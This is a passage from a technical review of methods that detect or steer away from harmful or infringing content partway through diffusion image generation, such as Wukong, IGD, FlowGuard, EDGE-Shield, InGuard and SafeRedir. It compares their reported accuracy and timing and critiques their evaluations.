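On I2P, this combination reduced the share of prompts that gave nude images from 60.7% to 9.8%. In a separate comparison on I2P, the share was 33.1% with a fixed negative prompt alone, 28.8% with the adaptive negative prompt, 31.2% with the noise adjustment and 9.7% with the full system. The full system was less effective against MMA-Diffusion, where 31.7% of prompts still gave nude images. Refusing flagged prompts would have reduced that share to at most 4.0%, so most of the prompts that still gave nude images had been correctly flagged.

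Comparisons with other defences depend heavily on how researchers run them. ESD, which fine-tunes a generator to remove a concept such as nudity, let through 12.1% of sexual I2P prompts in tests by Sun and colleagues but 76% in tests by Yang and colleagues, though both groups judged the images with NudeNet. On SneakyPrompt prompts, the figures were 13.0% or less and 87%. Differences this large are more likely to come from the set-up than from the choice of prompts, and they make either paper's claimed lead over ESD hard to interpret.

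### Wukong: searching the attention layer for harmful concepts

Wukong makes use of the generator's cross-attention, which matches queries from the image regions with keys from the prompt's tokens. In symbols, the layer computes

softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d)·V

Each entry of Q·Kᵀ measures how well one region matches one token, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Liu and colleagues plotted these matches for the word "car" and found that they were strongest where the car would appear, even in early steps. They then plotted the matches for the word "sexual" on an image of a naked woman. The word was not in the prompt, but the matches were strongest around her body.

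Wukong therefore looks for seven words, one for each kind of harm, whatever the prompt contains. Some categories need a shorter name, so "illegal activity" becomes "illegal" and "self-harm" becomes "wound". Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns these words into vectors E. If φ is the hidden state just before the last cross-attention layer, Wukong computes

Q = W_key·E

K = W_query·φ

V = W_new·φ

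F = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d)·V

W_key and W_query are the layer's existing weights and stay fixed, while W_new is a new matrix. The words now supply the queries and the regions supply the keys, but the match between a word and a region is calculated as before.

With the roles swapped, softmax in Wukong compares the regions for each harmful concept, whereas in the original layer it compares the tokens for each region. Suppose an image has four regions, and their match scores for "violence" are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the first region a weight of 0.71 and each of the others about 0.10. But if all four scores are the same, every region gets a weight of 0.25, whether the scores are 5 or 0. The attention weights therefore show where a concept fits best, but not whether it is present.

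For that, Wukong needs the values and a trained classifier. The weighted average F contains one vector for each concept, and a small neural network turns each vector into a probability between 0 and 1. If the highest of the seven probabilities exceeds 0.5, Wukong stops the run.

### Training on images instead of prompts

To train and test Wukong, Liu and colleagues built Wukong-Demons, a dataset with labels for individual images. They had GPT-4o-mini list at least 50 concepts for each kind of harm, then generated 20 short scene descriptions for each concept. Stable Diffusion XL made ten images from each of the 7,640 prompts, using ten recorded seeds, for 76,400 images in total.

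GPT-4o-mini labeled each image for all seven kinds of harm, with OpenAI's moderation model as a second check. When the two disagreed, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the moderation result and had it reassess the image. They checked about 10% of the images by hand, mostly the disputed ones, and reported high agreement with the final labels.

In total, 54.29% of the images were unsafe, and 90.26% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe image. Many prompts therefore produced both safe and unsafe images. Liu and colleagues used 70% of the prompts for training, along with an equal number of MSCOCO captions as safe examples.

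The table compares Wukong's AUROC with that of OpenAI's moderation service, the best of the seven text filters in every one of these tests.

| Test set | Wukong | Best text filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wukong-Demons | 0.955 | 0.783 |
| CoPro | 0.936 | 0.838 |
| I2P | 0.877 | 0.818 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.918 | 0.593 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.879 | 0.579 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.834 | 0.651 |

Wukong did best on prompts like those it had trained on. CoPro's prompts are also fairly similar to the training prompts, because a language model wrote the unsafe ones from lists of harmful concepts, a method that Liu and colleagues adapted for their own dataset. On I2P, which contains prompts from real users, Wukong's lead over the text filter shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06. This smaller lead is probably the best available guide to its advantage on ordinary traffic.

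Wukong's lead is larger on adversarial prompts, but the text filters' scores look suspicious. The blacklist's AUROC on SneakyPrompt was only 0.18, while a filter that flagged nothing would get 0.5. For a filter with only yes-or-no outputs, an AUROC of 0.18 means that it flagged safe cases at least 63 percentage points more often than unsafe ones. It is hard to see why a list of forbidden words would do that, which casts some doubt on how Liu and colleagues computed these scores.

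In the abstract, Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but they explain in the appendix that they did not compare the two directly. It remains unknown how much accuracy Wukong loses compared with a good filter on the finished image.

Removing parts of Wukong shows how much each contributes. Replacing the attention step with a plain average over all regions lowered AUROC on Wukong-Demons from 0.955 to 0.865. That is still higher than every text filter, so much of the detection does not depend on finding the right region. Training with one safe-or-unsafe label instead of seven separate ones gave 0.893. Removing the small neural network had the largest effect, reducing AUROC to 0.781.

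### How the warning changes from step to step

Yang and colleagues tested IGD at every fifth step on the plain set. Its performance first fell, then recovered.

| Step | Accuracy | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.96% | 0.955 | 26.1% |
| 10 | 84.47% | 0.921 | 35.1% |
| 15 | 80.76% | 0.883 | 53.6% |
| 20 | 83.62% | 0.912 | 42.4% |
| 30 | 85.01% | 0.930 | 35.7% |
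| 40 | 88.18% | 0.953 | 26.4% |
| 50 | 90.26% | 0.962 | 20.6% |

Accuracy drops by ten percentage points between steps 5 and 15. This dip is too large to be chance, because with 1,294 prompts and captions the standard error of each accuracy figure is about one point. Yang and colleagues describe the signal as stable across steps and don't explain the dip. It might occur because the predicted noise mostly reflects the prompt early on and the picture later.

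Sun and colleagues also found a strong early signal. They plotted the predicted noise for 500 sexual and 500 harmless prompts using t-SNE, a method that places similar examples close together on a flat map. The two groups were most distinct in the first few steps and gradually mixed as generation continued. This matches the first part of IGD's curve but not its recovery after step 15. But a t-SNE map is weaker evidence than a tested classifier, because two groups can overlap on the map and still be separable in the full data.

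In *UniNDM*, the successor to NDM, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation for the early signal. They argue that the concentration of meaning in the predicted noise grows with the square of the timestep, which is conventionally highest at the start of generation. They also extend the method to diffusion transformers, a newer design that replaces the U-Net these versions of Stable Diffusion use for denoising. Liu and colleagues leave extending Wukong to diffusion transformers for future work. This may be harder because Wukong reuses the weights of a separate cross-attention layer, while the diffusion transformers that Huang and colleagues studied process text and image in a single attention layer.

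Wukong's AUROC is above 0.7 on all three main test sets at step 1, rises as the picture takes shape and peaks within the first ten steps. At step 10, when Wukong is at or near its best, IGD is already getting worse. The two tests differ in generator, input, classifier and labels, so it is unclear which of these accounts for the different patterns.

*Detect-and-Guide* (2025) also searches attention maps for harmful concepts, but it uses a learned text vector instead of a fixed word such as "sexual". Its results support the idea that a map from a single step can be enough for detection, without combining maps from several steps.

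The results at step 1 depend heavily on what each method has to predict. NDM flags 93.5% to 96.0% of harmful prompts at that step, but it only has to recognize that a prompt came from a harmful collection. Wukong has the harder task of predicting whether a particular image will be harmful, and its AUROC is just over 0.7. OpenAI's text filter scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on the same three sets, so for this task the first step may offer no advantage over reading the prompt.

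Checking at step 1 instead of step 10 would save Wukong's operator only about 1.3 seconds, based on timings by Liu and colleagues. The classifier takes 0.12 seconds in either case, nearly as long as a full denoising step.

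## Can an unfinished image be previewed and checked?

A program can decode an unfinished latent into a rough picture and run an image classifier on it. In 50-step generators, useful previews tend to appear around steps 20 to 30, later than IGD and Wukong can flag harmful content. But one classifier can work with several generators, because their pictures look alike even when their latents differ in shape and scale.

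### Two things to decode

A detector can decode either the noisy latent itself or the clean estimate.

The latent is mostly noise for much of the run. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, after 20 of 50 steps the weights in the mixture are about 0.16 for the image and 0.99 for the noise. The decoder has learned to decode clean latents, so decoding such a noisy one produces mostly colored static.

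The clean estimate removes the noise that the network has just predicted, at almost no extra cost. Many newer generators use a variant of diffusion called flow matching, in which the mixture is simpler:

z_t = t·x + (1−t)·ε

Here x is the finished latent, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The network predicts the velocity v = x − ε, which points from the noise to the image. Adding (1−t)·v to the noisy latent cancels the noise and leaves x, so the clean estimate is

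x̂ = z_t + (1−t)·v̂

*EDGE-Shield* (Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) compared decoding the noisy latent with decoding the clean estimate in a filter that looks for copyrighted characters, real people's faces and artists' styles. On Z-Image-Turbo, a generator that takes nine steps, decoding the noisy latent gave an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, for the first three steps and became reliable only from about step 7. Decoding the clean estimate worked from step 1. On Qwen-Image, which takes 50 steps, the clean estimate helped much less early on, and the gain became noticeable only between steps 20 and 30. Sample pictures from a 40-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed similar timing.

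*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that early estimates are poor because the network generally predicts an average over the finished images that could have led to the current noisy latent. If half of those images show a clothed person and half a naked one, the estimate is a blur of both. Z-Image-Turbo may do better at step 1 because it finishes in nine steps and so has to make large, accurate jumps from the beginning.

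### FlowGuard: a cheap preview of the noisy latent

*FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) decodes the latent while it is still noisy. The team, a different one from that behind IGD, wanted a single detector for many generators and made it work with a simple decoder, a filter and a particular order of training.

The decoder is a linear formula fitted separately for each generator:

preview = W·z_t + b

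Fitting finds the W and b that minimize the squared difference between this preview and the output of the generator's own decoder. The problem has no false minima, so gradient descent finds the best fit. About 100 pairs of latents and images were enough for recognizable previews of 128 by 128 pixels, although the final experiments used 2,000 pairs per generator. The colors are off and the details blurred, but a viewer can still tell what the picture shows. The smallest of these decoders has 12 parameters, just enough to compute three color values from the four numbers at each position of a latent like Stable Diffusion's.

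Because the decoder is linear, its preview of a noisy latent is a faint preview of the image with decoded noise on top. FlowGuard then applies a low-pass filter, which uses a Fourier transform to split the preview into coarser and finer patterns, deletes those finer than a cutoff, and reassembles the rest. This removes more noise than image because, as Yi and colleagues explained, large shapes stand out from the noise better than fine details.

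A vision transformer, a standard type of image classifier, classifies the filtered preview. It is trained in four stages on increasingly noisy previews, taken from steps 30 to 49, then 25 to 45, then 20 to 40 and finally 20 to 30. A small extra penalty discourages it from giving different scores to different steps of the same run. The labels are output-level, meaning that each preview gets the label of its finished image. Qwen3-VL-32B, a large vision-language model, labeled the training images, and people labeled the test images.

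Yang and colleagues report that both the filter and the training order improved the results. With the full method, the F1 score rose from 0.75 on the noisiest previews to 0.95 at the end of the run. (F1 equals 2·precision·recall/(precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful and recall is the true-positive rate.) A version without the staged training peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49. But that version was trained at a fixed noise level and never on cleaner previews, so the test shows that variety in the training data helps, but not that the order matters. A fairer comparison would have trained it on the same range of steps as the full method, in random order.

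FlowGuard reports that its linear decoder also saves time, taking 0.2 seconds compared with 8.1 for the standard decoder. The 8.1-second figure is hard to reconcile with EDGE-Shield, where text encoding, one denoising step, a full decode and the comparison with reference images took 0.45 seconds in total on the same type of graphics processor. Unless an operator decodes at many steps, the linear decoder probably saves only a fraction of a second per check. The reduction in memory, from about 3,100 MiB to under 500 MiB for a single image, may be more useful.

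### FlowGuard on generators it has not seen

Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on images from five generators. For each of four others, they fitted a new linear decoder, which needs no safety labels, and left the classifier unchanged. The table shows results at step 20 of 50. The last column is the F1 a detector would get by flagging every image, calculated from the number of safe and unsafe images in each test set.

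| Generator | In training? | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Flux 1 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Flux 2 | Yes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-Image | No | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
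| Z-Image | No | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | No | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe images from Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5. Similarity to a training generator doesn't explain how well it transfers, since it did badly on version 3.5 despite being trained on version 3. Its precision remained good on both generators, so the classifier may still rank their images fairly well and just need a lower threshold. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would have shown whether this is the case.

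The high F1 on Qwen-Image is less impressive than it looks because about 71% of that test set is unsafe, so flagging every image would already give an F1 of 0.83. The precision, recall and test set sizes imply that FlowGuard flagged about 27% of the safe pictures from Qwen-Image and about 8% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.

Ordinary image classifiers did little better than chance on the same previews. Falconsai, a widely used NSFW filter, put every preview in the same class, and its accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%. The accuracy of LlavaGuard, a safety model that reads images and text, ranged from 45% to 62%. Neither had trained on noisy previews, so these results show that an operator can't simply run an existing filter early, but they don't show that FlowGuard's design is better than the alternatives.

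Some of the baseline figures also look wrong. For the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on Stable Diffusion 3, the paper lists a recall of 100%, a precision of 2% and an accuracy of 51%, which cannot all be true when half the images are unsafe. Swapping precision and recall makes the numbers fit. The claimed improvement of over 30% in F1 may therefore be unreliable.

Yang and colleagues did not compare FlowGuard with IGD or Wukong because, they said, the data were unavailable and those methods do not work across generators. They also did not test their lightweight decoder on clean estimates, though it could decode them just as easily.

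### Matching previews against reference images

A classifier has to learn each kind of forbidden content in advance. That is impractical for copyrighted characters and private individuals, because new ones keep appearing. EDGE-Shield instead compares the preview with a set of reference images, so an operator can add a new face without training anything.

An image encoder first turns each reference into a vector of length 1, and the program stores these vectors as the rows of a matrix R. During generation, it decodes the clean estimate with the generator's own decoder and encodes the result as a vector e. It then computes

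s = R·e/|e|

Each entry of s is the cosine similarity between the preview and one reference. If the largest entry exceeds a threshold, generation stops. One matrix multiplication computes all the entries, so the checking time stayed nearly constant as the number of references grew from 10 to 140.

Taniguchi and colleagues tested EDGE-Shield on two public datasets, with one matching and one unrelated prompt for each character, person or style. Its AUROC was 0.857 at step 1 of 9 on Z-Image-Turbo and 0.844 at step 25 of 50 on Qwen-Image. The best method that checked finished images, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, scored 0.841 and 0.831. EDGE-Shield produced its result about 79% sooner on Z-Image-Turbo and about 50% sooner on Qwen-Image.

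Checking a preview worked as well as checking the finished picture, probably in part because EDGE-Shield uses a different and better method of comparison. The labels may also limit how well any check can score, because a matching prompt counts as a violation even if the generator fails to draw the character. Other researchers had checked that the prompts work, but with other generators. Results varied by dataset and kind of content. On one dataset, the AUROC was 0.988 for both characters and faces. On the other, it was 0.827 for characters, 0.845 for faces and 0.645 for artistic styles, where the generated style often differed from the reference.

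The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the negative examples came from unrelated prompts. A filter in real use would have to tell a protected character from a legitimate lookalike.

### Classifying the clean estimate without decoding it

InGuard, a system from Alibaba, also uses the clean estimate but skips the decoder. Its detector is an ordinary image classifier, ConvNeXt-Base, with a new first layer that accepts latents instead of red, green and blue values.

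The classifier was pretrained to recognize shapes and objects in pixels, and that ability does not transfer directly to latents. Wang and colleagues therefore train it in two phases. In the first, the classifier is given the latent of a photograph and learns to produce the same internal features that an unchanged copy produces when it processes the photograph itself. This phase needs no safety labels, and encoding a photograph takes 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, compared with 5 to 28 seconds for generating an image. In the second phase, the classifier trains on labeled clean estimates from real runs and learns to recognize pornography, gore and five cartoon characters.

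The first phase matters most when labeled data are scarce. On Z-Image-Turbo, it raised the average F1 by 3.55 percentage points with 5,000 training examples and by 0.82 with 50,000.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues compared their detector directly with a filter on the finished image, using the same type of classifier for both. They tested five generators, checking each run after 44.4% to 50% of its steps. Average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower than on the finished image, so for these kinds of harm, waiting for the second half of the run improves detection very little. However, the detector needs separate training for each generator, which FlowGuard was designed to avoid.

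On Z-Image-Turbo, the detector caught 95.6% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 9.4% of safe ones. InGuard also has a classifier that reads only the encoded prompt. On the same generator, it caught 98.8% of the requests that produced unsafe images but also flagged 39% of those that produced safe ones. Checking the emerging image avoided most of these false alarms but missed slightly more unsafe cases.

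The full system uses the prompt classifier to refuse the worst requests. It edits the encoding of moderately risky prompts to push them away from concepts such as nudity and blood, then runs the latent detector on everything that reaches generation. Between 97.9% and 98.8% of requests ended safely, counting refusals as safe, compared with 44% to 57% with no protection. The system blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests. This is well below the detector's 9.4%, probably because it excludes requests with a risky prompt and a safe image, which are the hardest to get right.

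### Steering after an alarm

Stopping a run leaves the user without an image. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) instead use the preview to correct the image. Their method works on three versions of Stable Diffusion.

A slow but capable checker decodes the clean estimate, scores it with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, and takes a weighted average of the scores. A small neural network, called a probe, is then trained to predict this average directly from the clean estimate and the step number. The probe replaces the checker during generation, so the program doesn't have to decode anything or call an outside service.

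The probe's AUROC of 0.96 measures how well it reproduces the checker's verdict on the same unfinished preview, not how well it predicts the finished image. Han and Lee offer indirect evidence on how closely previews match final images. They compared the two using CLIP, a model that represents image content as vectors, and found that the similarity passed 0.90 only after 35 of 50 steps and 0.95 after 40. Some harmful content is surely recognizable before then, since a preview can resemble the final image in some respects but not others.

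Every five steps, a second small network receives the probe's score, along with summary statistics of the noisy latent and the predicted noise, and chooses a strength a between 0 and 1. The method then changes the predicted noise:

ε̃ = ε̂ − κ·a·d

Here κ is a fixed scale and d is an unsafe direction, which represents what the user's prompt and an unsafe phrase have in common. To find d, the generator predicts the noise for the prompt, the unsafe phrase and an empty prompt. Subtracting the empty prompt's prediction from the other two shows how the prompt and the unsafe phrase push each number in the latent. Where they push in the same direction, d is the smaller of the two pushes, and elsewhere it is zero. If the prompt pushes a number by 0.3 and the unsafe phrase pushes it by 0.2, d is 0.2. If the prompt instead pushes it by −0.3, d is 0 and the correction leaves the number unchanged.

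The second network learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). It receives a reward when the probe's score falls and a penalty for intervening strongly or moving far from the original run. At the end, it receives a further reward for an attractive, safe image that matches the prompt.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of inappropriate images fell from 41% to 21% for I2P prompts, and from 49% to 17% for adversarial versions of those prompts. This is a modest improvement over earlier methods such as SAFREE, which edits the prompt's encoding and reached 21% and 20%. The paper reports its 21% figure as 19% in another table. The probe's running score seems important, because the share rose to 31% without the reward based on it.

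The method had a clearer advantage when harmful content appeared partway through generation. Han and Lee started runs on a harmless prompt, then switched to a sexual one and altered the latent slightly to make an inappropriate image more likely. When they switched after 15 steps, 28% of the method's images were inappropriate, compared with 62% for SAFREE. When they switched after 35 steps, the figures were 48% and 63%. A late alarm leaves few steps to correct the image, but an operator willing to discard it can still do so at step 49.

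### What stopping early saves

If a detector stops a share f of all runs after step k of N, the share of denoising steps saved is

f·(1 − k/N)

Stopping at step 10 of 50 saves 80% of the steps on a flagged image. But if only 1% of requests are flagged, it saves just 0.8% of the steps across all requests. The table applies the formula to the detectors described here.

| Detector and generator | Check after | Steps saved on a stopped run | Total saved if 1% of runs stop |
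|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE-Shield, Z-Image-Turbo | 1 of 9 | 89% | 0.89% |
| FlowGuard | 20 of 50 | 60% | 0.60% |
| InGuard, Z-Image-Turbo | 4 of 9 | 56% | 0.56% |
| EDGE-Shield, Qwen-Image | 25 of 50 | 50% | 0.50% |

Savings in steps overstate savings in time, because the check itself takes time. EDGE-Shield skips 89% of the steps on Z-Image-Turbo but shortens the wait for a verdict by only 79%. Wang and colleagues caution that their own savings figures leave out the classifier's overhead and apply only to runs that the detector stops.

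The check adds time to every request but saves time only when it stops a run. In the timings by Liu and colleagues, Wukong's classifier takes 0.12 seconds and skipping 40 steps saves 5.6 seconds, so the check reduces the average time per request only if it stops more than about 2% of runs. If it stops 1%, it saves an average of 0.056 seconds per request but adds 0.12. The threshold is lower if the check replaces a filter on the finished image, since that filter would also have taken time.

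False alarms make early stopping appear to save more computation than it does. Suppose 1% of requests would give harmful images, and a detector at step 10 of 50 catches 90% of them while flagging 10% of the harmless ones. It stops 10.8% of all runs and appears to save 8.6% of all steps, but stopping harmful images saves only 0.72%. If everyone whose harmless image was stopped tries again and succeeds, the ten wasted steps on each of those runs add about 2% to the total. That is more than the 0.72% saved, so the operator uses more computation than with no early check.

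## Does the early warning come from the picture or from the prompt?

NDM flags harmful requests at the first of 50 denoising steps, IGD at the fifth and Wukong at the tenth. But *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier given only the noisy latent was right about 50% of the time at early steps, which is no better than guessing. The results are compatible because the three early detectors read numbers that the network computes from the latent and the prompt together. Most of their early success probably comes from the prompt, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that separates the prompt's contribution from that of the emerging picture.

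### What each input contributes

SafeRedir is an add-on for Stable Diffusion that steers images away from forbidden content. At each denoising step, a classifier checks whether the run looks unsafe. If it does, SafeRedir alters the encoded prompt (the text encoder's output vectors) and the run continues. The full classifier receives the noisy latent, the encoded prompt and the step number.

Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on 600 pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without the unsafe concept. In one pair, a woman on a beach is naked in one prompt and well-clothed in the other. Half of the pairs used adversarial versions of the unsafe prompt. They ran each prompt with two seeds and gave every latent from a run the label of its prompt. Since the two prompts in a pair share a setting, the classifier has little besides the unsafe concept to distinguish them by.

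They also trained versions with fewer inputs. The table gives the share of cases that each version detected correctly, first averaged over all steps and then counting a case as detected if the version got it right at any step.

| Inputs | IGMU, average | IGMU, any step | MMA, average | MMA, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 89.17% | 97.20% | 51.68% | 93.50% |
| Latent | 66.98% | 93.76% | 42.37% | 90.12% |
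| Prompt and latent | 99.46% | 99.60% | 64.29% | 99.22% |
| Prompt, latent and step number | 99.73% | 99.98% | 74.72% | 99.60% |

IGMU is a standard set whose unsafe prompts contain explicit words such as "nude". MMA contains only adversarial sexual prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

With the latent alone, accuracy starts near 50% and rises steadily, which the averages don't show. The latent becomes informative only later in the run, and even on MMA, early detection from it rarely exceeded 70%. Adding the step number raised the average on MMA by ten points, perhaps because the classifier can then rely on the prompt while the latent is mostly noise and on the latent once a picture has formed.

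SafeRedir as a whole relies heavily on the latent. With all inputs, 99.84% of the images from sexual prompts contained no detectable nudity. That share fell to 52.24% without the latent and to 67.97% without the encoded prompt. But these figures reflect both detection and correction, because the part of SafeRedir that alters the prompt uses the same inputs.

### Why the any-step scores are higher

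The any-step score counts a case as detected if the classifier gets it right at any of the 50 steps. This matches how SafeRedir works, since a single alarm triggers a correction, but the score also makes a weak detector look strong. A classifier that is right 42% of the time, with independent errors at each step, would be right at least once in ten steps 99.6% of the time. The latent-only version reached only 90.12% on MMA after 50 steps because consecutive latents are similar, so it tends to repeat its mistakes. A harmless run can also set off a false alarm at any of the 50 steps, and the comparison doesn't include false-positive rates.

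The prompt-only classifier's average and any-step scores should be equal, because its only input, the encoded prompt, is the same at all 50 steps. On MMA, however, they are 51.68% and 93.50%. Liu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that manipulated prompts make detection unstable, but something other than the prompt must have changed between steps. A training technique that randomly hides parts of the prompt may have been left on during the test. Without an explanation for the gap, the 51.68% is a doubtful measure of how well harmful content can be detected from the prompt alone.

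### How the prompt gets into the latent

The program draws the starting latent x_1 at random, without using the prompt. Starting latents therefore have the same distribution for harmful and harmless requests. A detector given only x_1 can't tell these requests apart, so its AUROC on prompt-level labels must be 0.5.

The network computes the predicted noise at step 1 from both x_1 and the prompt. If two prompts start from the same seed, any difference between their first noise predictions comes from the prompts. NDM's success at step 1 therefore shows that the network responds differently to sexual prompts than to ordinary captions. The stronger guidance that NDM uses for detection amplifies the prompt's effect on the prediction.

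Only a fraction of the difference reaches the next latent. Substituting the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues into the DDIM formula, for a run of 50 evenly spaced steps, gives

x_2 ≈ 1.22·x_1 − 0.22·ε̂_1

After one step from the same seed, the gap between two prompts' latents is thus about 0.22 times the gap between their noise predictions. A latent-only detector has to find this faint trace of the prompt among random numbers that differ from run to run. The trace grows with each step, and by the end of the run the latent is the picture. This fits the results of SafeRedir and of FlowGuard, whose previews of the noisy latent became useful at around step 20.

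Wukong also has access to the prompt from the start, because it reads the network after cross-attention layers have mixed the prompt in.

With DDIM, the starting latent and the prompt together determine the finished image, so the latent carries information about that image. An early detector could use this information, but the results so far don't show whether any detector does.

### Harmful meaning or a different writing style?

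IGD takes its labels from the prompts. Its unsafe prompts come from I2P, and its safe ones are MSCOCO captions. A detector could separate the two groups by harmful meaning, by style or by the finished image.

A simple calculation shows that the finished image can't account for IGD's score. Suppose that a share u of the images from I2P prompts are harmful and that captions never give harmful images. A detector that recognized harmful images perfectly, and nothing else, would rank that share above the captions and tie on the rest:

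AUROC = u + (1 − u)/2 = (1 + u)/2

In the Wukong study, Liu and colleagues found a u of 0.32 for Stable Diffusion XL, which would give an AUROC of 0.66. IGD reached 0.955 at step 5. The share may be higher for IGD's generator, but even a u of 0.8 would allow only 0.90. IGD must therefore respond to something about the prompts that is present whether or not the image turns out harmful.

Style is probably not the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues also tested IGD on 500 toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan, which earlier researchers had chosen partly because their syntax resembled that of MSCOCO captions. IGD's accuracy was 89.70%, close to its 90.96% on I2P. They also trained a classifier to sort the noise at step 5 into eight classes, the seven kinds of harm and harmless. It recognized 94% of the harmless captions and 67% of the "shocking" prompts, its best result for any kind of harm.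 Random guessing would give 12.5%. All the harmful prompts came from I2P, so the classifier could not have distinguished the kinds of harm by differences between datasets.

Both tests suggest that the predicted noise reflects the prompt's meaning, but neither requires a picture. Detoxify, a filter that reads only text, reached 99.70% accuracy on the 4chan prompts, ten percentage points higher than IGD.

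### Labels for images leave the question open

Wukong labels each finished image, which is a fairer test, but a detector can still do well on such labels by reading the prompt. Suppose one prompt gives harmful images 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A detector that gives every image from the same prompt the same score can have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't tell a harmful image from a harmless one when both come from the same prompt.

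In Wukong-Demons, 54.29% of the images are unsafe, but 90.26% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image in ten. About 36% of all images are therefore safe ones from prompts that also produced unsafe ones. Each of these prompts produced at most nine safe images, so at least 40% of all prompts must have produced both kinds.

These figures also limit how well a detector could do from the prompt alone, even if it were given the exact rate at which each prompt produces unsafe images, but nothing about the seed. Its AUROC would be only 0.61 if all the prompts that ever gave an unsafe image did so equally often, but 0.97, slightly above Wukong's 0.955, if as few prompts as possible had mixed results. The test data also include MSCOCO captions, which such a detector could easily recognize as safe. With one caption for every unsafe prompt, the proportion used in training, the 0.61 would rise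 to 0.88. Wukong's overall score could therefore come mostly from the prompt.

Wukong's lead over text filters doesn't rule this out, because most of those filters were ready-made tools that weren't trained on how Stable Diffusion XL responds to particular prompts. A classifier trained on the encoded prompts with Wukong's image labels would be a better comparison.

Wukong's AUROC rises over the first few steps, which is the best sign that it uses the picture. The full prompt is available at step 1, so the gain may come from the image taking shape. But it may also come from the network representing the prompt more clearly once its input is less noisy.

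### Holding the prompt fixed

To separate the two sources, a researcher could keep the prompt the same and change only the seed:

1. Choose prompts that the detector has not trained on and that give both harmful and harmless images.
2. Generate many images from each prompt, record the detector's score at every step, and label the finished images.
3. Within each prompt, compare every harmful image with every harmless one and count how often the harmful one has the higher score, with ties counting as half.
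4. Combine the counts across prompts, separately for each step.

The result is a within-prompt AUROC. A detector that reads only the prompt gets exactly 0.5, because it gives every image from the same prompt the same score. An AUROC reliably above 0.5 must come from the starting noise or the developing picture. Plotting the AUROC against the step number would show when the picture itself starts to provide a warning. An ordinary image classifier applied to the finished images would provide a ceiling, which is needed because some labels within a prompt will be borderline.

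Wukong-Demons has most of the data for this test, with ten recorded seeds per prompt and a label for every image. About 760 of its prompts are set aside for testing. If at least 40% of those produce both harmful and safe images, as in the whole dataset, that leaves at least 300 or so prompts, each with 9 to 25 harmful-safe pairs to compare. However, Liu and colleagues drew only one random seed per prompt for their evaluation, so their scores don't show whether the early warning comes from the picture or from the prompt.

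Mixed outcomes were also common in *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data lead to unsafe images, which ran 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. Of these prompts, 57% never gave an unsafe image, 40% gave one for some seeds, and 2% gave one for every seed. The study also computed the average difference between the encodings of unsafe and safe prompts and removed that direction from the encoded prompts. The share of unsafe images did not fall (15.6% before, 16.8% after), so that difference was not what made the images unsafe.

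### The same test for bananas

No study of harmful content appears to have published a within-prompt test, but *Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one for ordinary image features. Its system generates several candidates for the same prompt, such as a photo of four bananas, and tries to identify the wrong ones early to avoid finishing them. At step 8 of 40, it decodes the clean estimate and uses a vision model to check specific details, such as whether there are exactly four bananas.

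Fan and colleagues tested these judgments on pairs of candidates in which only one finished image was correct. The table shows the share of pairs in which each method scored the correct one higher on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Guessing would give 0.5. ImageReward is a model trained to rate finished images.

| Feature | Keystone, step 8 | Keystone, finished image | ImageReward, step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
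| Position | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Number of objects | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Two objects present | 0.73 | not listed | 0.61 |
| Color | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Right color on each object | 0.57 | not listed | 0.48 |

A fifth of the way through a run, the picture can already show more than the prompt does about how many objects it will contain and where they will be. Color was hard to judge even from the finished image. If the same is true of harmful content, a violent scene with several figures may be recognizable earlier than harm that depends on the color of a stain.

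SafeRedir's 50% may partly reflect the limits of its classifier, because a detector can fail even when the information is present. ImageReward scored close to chance on the same previews from which Keystone counted the objects correctly 86% of the time. Keystone also had an easier input than SafeRedir, the clean estimate instead of the noisy latent.

Fan and colleagues also tested when these features become fixed. They used a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of ten steps and generated images in groups of six, varying only the noise at one step within each group. Changing the noise at either of the first two steps altered the verdict on the finished image far more often than changing it at steps 4 to 7.

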